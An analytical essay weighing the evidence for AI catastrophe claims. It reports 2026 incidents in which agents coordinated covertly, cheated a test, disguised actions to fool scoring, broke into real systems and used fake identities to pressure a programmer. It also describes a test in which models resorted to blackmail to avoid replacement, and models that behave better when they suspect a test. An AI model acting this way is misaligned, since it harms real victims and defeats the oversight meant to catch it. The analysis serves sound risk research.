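People who leave a company have different interests from people who run it. Coxon gave up his stake, though he would presumably have gained from a successful share sale. That is strong evidence that he was sincere, and it makes the marketing theory a poor explanation of his posts in particular. He could see whether his employers were cutting corners, so he is a useful witness on that question. His years of training models help less with his claim that AI could kill everyone, because that claim is a forecast.

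Resignations also come from a selected group. In a company of 4,000 people where one in a hundred would expect disaster whatever the evidence, 40 employees might resign in alarm even if AI were safe. One resignation is therefore weak evidence of what the other employees have seen. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier departures or joint statements since 2023. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development. The letter is harder to attribute to a few unusual people, but signing it was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up shares, and signers did not have to agree that extinction was likely.

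Outsiders such as Yoshua Bengio have no AI product to promote, so the theory that warnings are marketing does not apply to them. Some have other interests, since charities need donors and authors want readers. Outsiders also know less than employees about what the newest models can do. The two groups have different interests, so their agreement is some evidence for the warnings, but it is weaker evidence because they have read many of the same arguments.

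Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei all worked at Anthropic, where they could hear the same reasoning, so their warnings should not count as three independent ones either.

As with Mazur's alarms, the size of the audience is not evidence that the warning is correct. Coxon's posts reached 169 million views, while a very similar resignation message by Jan Leike of OpenAI had 6.1 million in 2024, according to Lichtenberg.

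## The evidence behind AI catastrophe claims

Apart from the opinions of experts and company staff, the evidence for the AI catastrophe claim consists of real break-ins by AI agents, controlled tests in which models misbehaved, and a theoretical argument about systems more capable than people. Only the theoretical argument addresses catastrophe itself.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, without some of the safeguards it applies for customers. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

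The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the check they expected.

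OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The Decoder reports that they also compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the company did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July.

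OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which Anthropic had told models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. Anthropic judged these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend.

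Anthropic revised its conclusions in September, after a longer investigation that turned up a fourth incident. It now concluded that its models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. It also admitted relying too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the target was real, the model stopped only once the evidence was unambiguous. However, none of the models had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task.

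The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar incident, but it had given the agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Together with the count in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it gives these figures:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions against real people or organisations |
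|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The programmer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to infer that the exercise had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct.

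The known harm from all these incidents consists of stolen data and credentials, some deleted records and the cost of repairs.

### Tests and their realism

Incidents show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs or what causes it. In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published a controlled test of 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, a model working for a fictional company read emails revealing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement, so this figure is weak evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary office work.

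The researchers also had the model consider whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55 percent of runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of runs where it concluded it was being tested. This suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is.

A 2026 test suggests the opposite. Anthropic recreated a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have stopped if the targets had been real.

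Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from the models' awareness that someone is testing them. If it comes from awareness, the improvement may not carry over to real use.

Safeguards also make a large difference. When OpenAI tested its models with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but a low rate can still matter at a large scale. If agents misbehaved in 10 percent of test runs without safeguards and a hundredth as often with them, a million similar tasks with safeguards would still produce 1,000 cases.

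### From capable systems to loss of control

The theoretical argument predates all of these incidents. In outline, it runs:

1. Companies build agents that pursue goals over long periods and eventually surpass people at planning, research, persuasion and hacking.
2. Training rewards whatever behaviour scores well, so a system can acquire goals that its developers did not intend.
3. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal.
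4. A system with unintended goals therefore has a reason to resist correction, and if it is more capable than the people overseeing it, it can succeed.
5. People cannot regain control, and the system kills them or leaves them permanently powerless.

The break-ins support parts of the second and third steps. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack had rewarded attempts to cheat, and that these attempts had become more common during the run. Some agents also gathered access and credentials that might be useful to the group later, whether or not these helped with their own tasks.

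But the agents were seeking a test score, not power over people. Some volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, and several ended their runs early as a result. This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which every agent tries to preserve itself. It isn't reassuring, though, because agents that make sacrifices for one another may be harder to control than agents that compete.

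The fourth step assumes that a system would hold its unintended goal consistently enough to plan around its overseers, and that other safeguards, including other AI systems, would fail to stop it. The fifth step is even more speculative, because a system could escape human control without any reason to kill people. No incident or test has come close to either step.

### Two earlier gaps

People who warned about leaded gasoline and CFCs also had to reason from what they had observed to a harm that nobody had seen.

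| Warning | What people had observed | What they inferred | What connected the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline, 1925 | Lead poisoning in workers | Slower, milder harm to the public | The same poison at a lower dose |
| CFCs, 1974 | Chemical reactions in laboratories | Loss of ozone in the stratosphere | Measured reaction rates and known production |
| AI, 2026 | Break-ins and misbehaviour in tests | Permanent loss of control or extinction | A theory without measured rates |

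People disagreed about lead mainly over what dose was harmful, but no similar scale connects a stolen password to human extinction. A thousand more break-ins would show that AI agents often break into computers, but not that one could take permanent control. To do that, an agent would also have to overcome armies, governments and its dependence on people to run power stations.

The CFC warning is a closer match, because researchers could test its steps one at a time. AI researchers can do some of this too, for instance by measuring whether training increases cheating. But Molina and Rowland could also combine their measurements to estimate how much ozone would disappear. Nobody can take an 80 percent rate of harmful actions in a simulation and calculate the chance that people will lose control of AI.

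### Hill's viewpoints applied to AI

Hill's nine viewpoints are a way to test the claim that more capable AI, trained by present methods, raises the risk of losing control of it. No permanent loss of control has occurred, so most of the viewpoints apply only to smaller failures of control, such as the break-ins.

| Viewpoint | Smaller failures of control | Permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|
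| Strength | Partly fits: large differences between models, but not only in capability | Cannot apply |
| Consistency | Partly fits: several organisations saw failures, mostly in hacking tests | Cannot apply |
| Specificity | Fails: impossible tasks and missing safeguards also contribute | Cannot apply |
| Temporality | Fits: cheating increased during training, before the break-ins | Cannot apply |
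| Gradient | Fails on frequency: two newer models misbehaved less often | Cannot apply |
| Plausibility | Fits: training sometimes rewards cheating | Disputed |
| Coherence | Fits: simpler programs were already exploiting flaws in their scoring a decade ago | Disputed |
| Experiment | Partly fits: changing the training changed the behaviour | Cannot apply |
| Analogy | Weak | Weak: no earlier technology made plans of its own |

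The gradient is the result that fits the claim least well. If capability caused loss of control the way cigarettes cause lung cancer, newer models should misbehave more often, and in Anthropic's tests they misbehaved less. But risk also depends on what happens when a model misbehaves. Suppose an older model takes harmful actions in 80 percent of trials and gets past all safeguards in 1 percent of those cases, while a newer one takes them in 30 percent of trials but gets past the safeguards 5 percent of the time. The share of trials in which harmful actions succeed then rises from 0.8 to 1.5 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones for how often harmful actions get past safeguards.

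Anthropic found in experiments that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning. This supports the idea that training causes the problem, but it also suggests that developers can fix some of it.

Of Hill's viewpoints, only plausibility, coherence and analogy remain for permanent loss of control. These rely more on argument than on counting, and Shimonovich and colleagues found little use for coherence and analogy even in epidemiology. The evidence on smoking already had strength, consistency and a gradient in 1950. The AI claim could still be true, because Hill was judging associations that researchers had already observed, and most of his viewpoints could not have applied to ozone loss in 1974 either.

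### The evidence dilemma

A government that acts early on weak evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while one that waits for strong evidence may act too late to prevent the harm. Bengio and colleagues and the UN panel both describe this evidence dilemma. Which mistake is worse depends on how much the precaution costs, whether it can be reversed, and how soon better evidence will arrive. In 1976 the American government could have made the swine flu vaccine and waited before giving it to people. There was no similar compromise with leaded gasoline, because every year of waiting exposed more children to lead.

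*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) discusses the dilemma at length. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had asked for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report argues that policy should draw on experiments, simulations and historical cases as well as harm that has already happened. It points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. But that prediction is possible only because physicists understand the reactions involved, and nobody understands nearly as well how a future AI would behave.

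They conclude from the history of tobacco that companies may know more about a product's dangers than the public does, and that publishing the information is not enough if the industry can drown it out. They also criticize the first American cigarette warning, required from 1966, for saying only that smoking "may be hazardous". They conclude from the history of fossil fuels that a projection can be good evidence before the harm occurs, as Exxon's climate models were, and that independent experts should check what companies find. They say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives.

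These lessons justify inspecting AI companies, but they provide little evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. The main cases are tobacco, fossil fuels and early internet security, and in each the danger proved real. Pesticides, building codes and seat belts are examples of successful regulation. None of the six was a false alarm, so readers can't learn from them how often early action is a mistake.

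### How much proof to demand

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating can stop governments from ever getting that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what is easy to measure. A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-ten risk of disaster on each flight would have a 39 percent chance of completing nine flights safely.

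Casper and colleagues base their solution on the difference between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with an AI system, and weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone them. Process rules require developers to take steps such as registering their largest models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Because these steps produce more evidence, weak evidence is a reason to adopt them. The paper lists 15 such measures and argues that the burden of paperwork would be small compared with the possible harm.

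The incidents of 2026 support Casper and colleagues on this point. AISI and the companies chose to publish what they had found, and the first two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they liken today's calls for more evidence to those of the tobacco and oil industries. People also ask for more evidence when a warning is false, so the request alone doesn't show whether the warning is true.

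The people they criticise also have a serious case. The investor Martin Casado thinks governments should not depart from existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of older computer systems. Bommasani and 16 others argued in 2024 that policies requiring major commitments should meet a high standard of evidence. That standard would still allow process rules, and the California report recommends several of the measures on Casper's list. The two sides mainly disagree about expensive measures, such as stopping the development of more capable models.

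Narayanan and Kapoor object to those measures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's guess is not such a reason. Small differences between guesses can also greatly change the expected death toll. With eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01 percent chance means 800,000. Nobody can show that the larger figure is closer to the truth, yet it might seem to justify almost any restriction.

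Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As one reader replied, that is a confident forecast about the same uncertain future. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule works well for measures that are worth having in any case, such as better computer security, but it gives little guidance on measures that would be worthwhile only if the danger were real.

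### Whether smaller disasters would come first

The dilemma would be easier to resolve if AI were certain to cause limited disasters before a large one, because governments could wait for those and then respond. There is some reason to expect limited disasters first, since small accidents are usually more common than large ones, and less capable systems that try to escape control should often fail visibly. The break-ins of 2026 fit this pattern.

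There are two counterarguments. First, a system capable enough to foresee that people would shut it down for a small offence might behave well until it could succeed. Second, some dangers have a threshold. For example, a block of uranium below the critical mass does not produce a small nuclear explosion. Even so, Fermi's team could tell that they were approaching the threshold, because the neutron count climbed as they enlarged the pile.

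AI researchers could look for similar signs in how well agents evade monitoring. In the OpenAI incident, about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained actions that agents had disguised. The disguises were small in scale and meant only to fool the scoring program. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the system to conclude that nothing was real.

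How much a quiet period should reassure people depends on how likely a smaller disaster is to precede a catastrophe. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 10 percent chance, and a smaller disaster a 20 percent chance if no catastrophe is coming. If a coming catastrophe would have an 80 percent chance of being preceded by a smaller disaster, a long period without one should lower the estimate of catastrophe to about 3 percent. If that chance were 30 percent, the estimate should fall only to about 9 percent.

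### What would count against the claim

People who make the AI catastrophe claim should be able to name observations that would lower their estimate. Several are possible within a few years:

- More capable models misbehave less often, and do less damage when they do, in tests that they cannot distinguish from real work.
- Training that removes one kind of misbehaviour also prevents kinds that the developers did not train against.
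- Researchers learn to identify a model's goals from its internal workings, and correctly predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations.
- Weaker AI systems reliably catch stronger ones that researchers have deliberately trained to evade them.
- Agents run for months with access to money and computing power, and take no more of either than their tasks require.
- AI progress stalls well short of the abilities that a takeover would need.

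Good behaviour in a test would be much weaker evidence of safety if the model recognised the test, since a safe system and a deceptive one would both behave well. A lack of reported incidents would also be weak evidence unless someone was looking for them. Anthropic found its first three incidents only by searching 141,006 old test runs, and that search missed the fourth, which dated from January.
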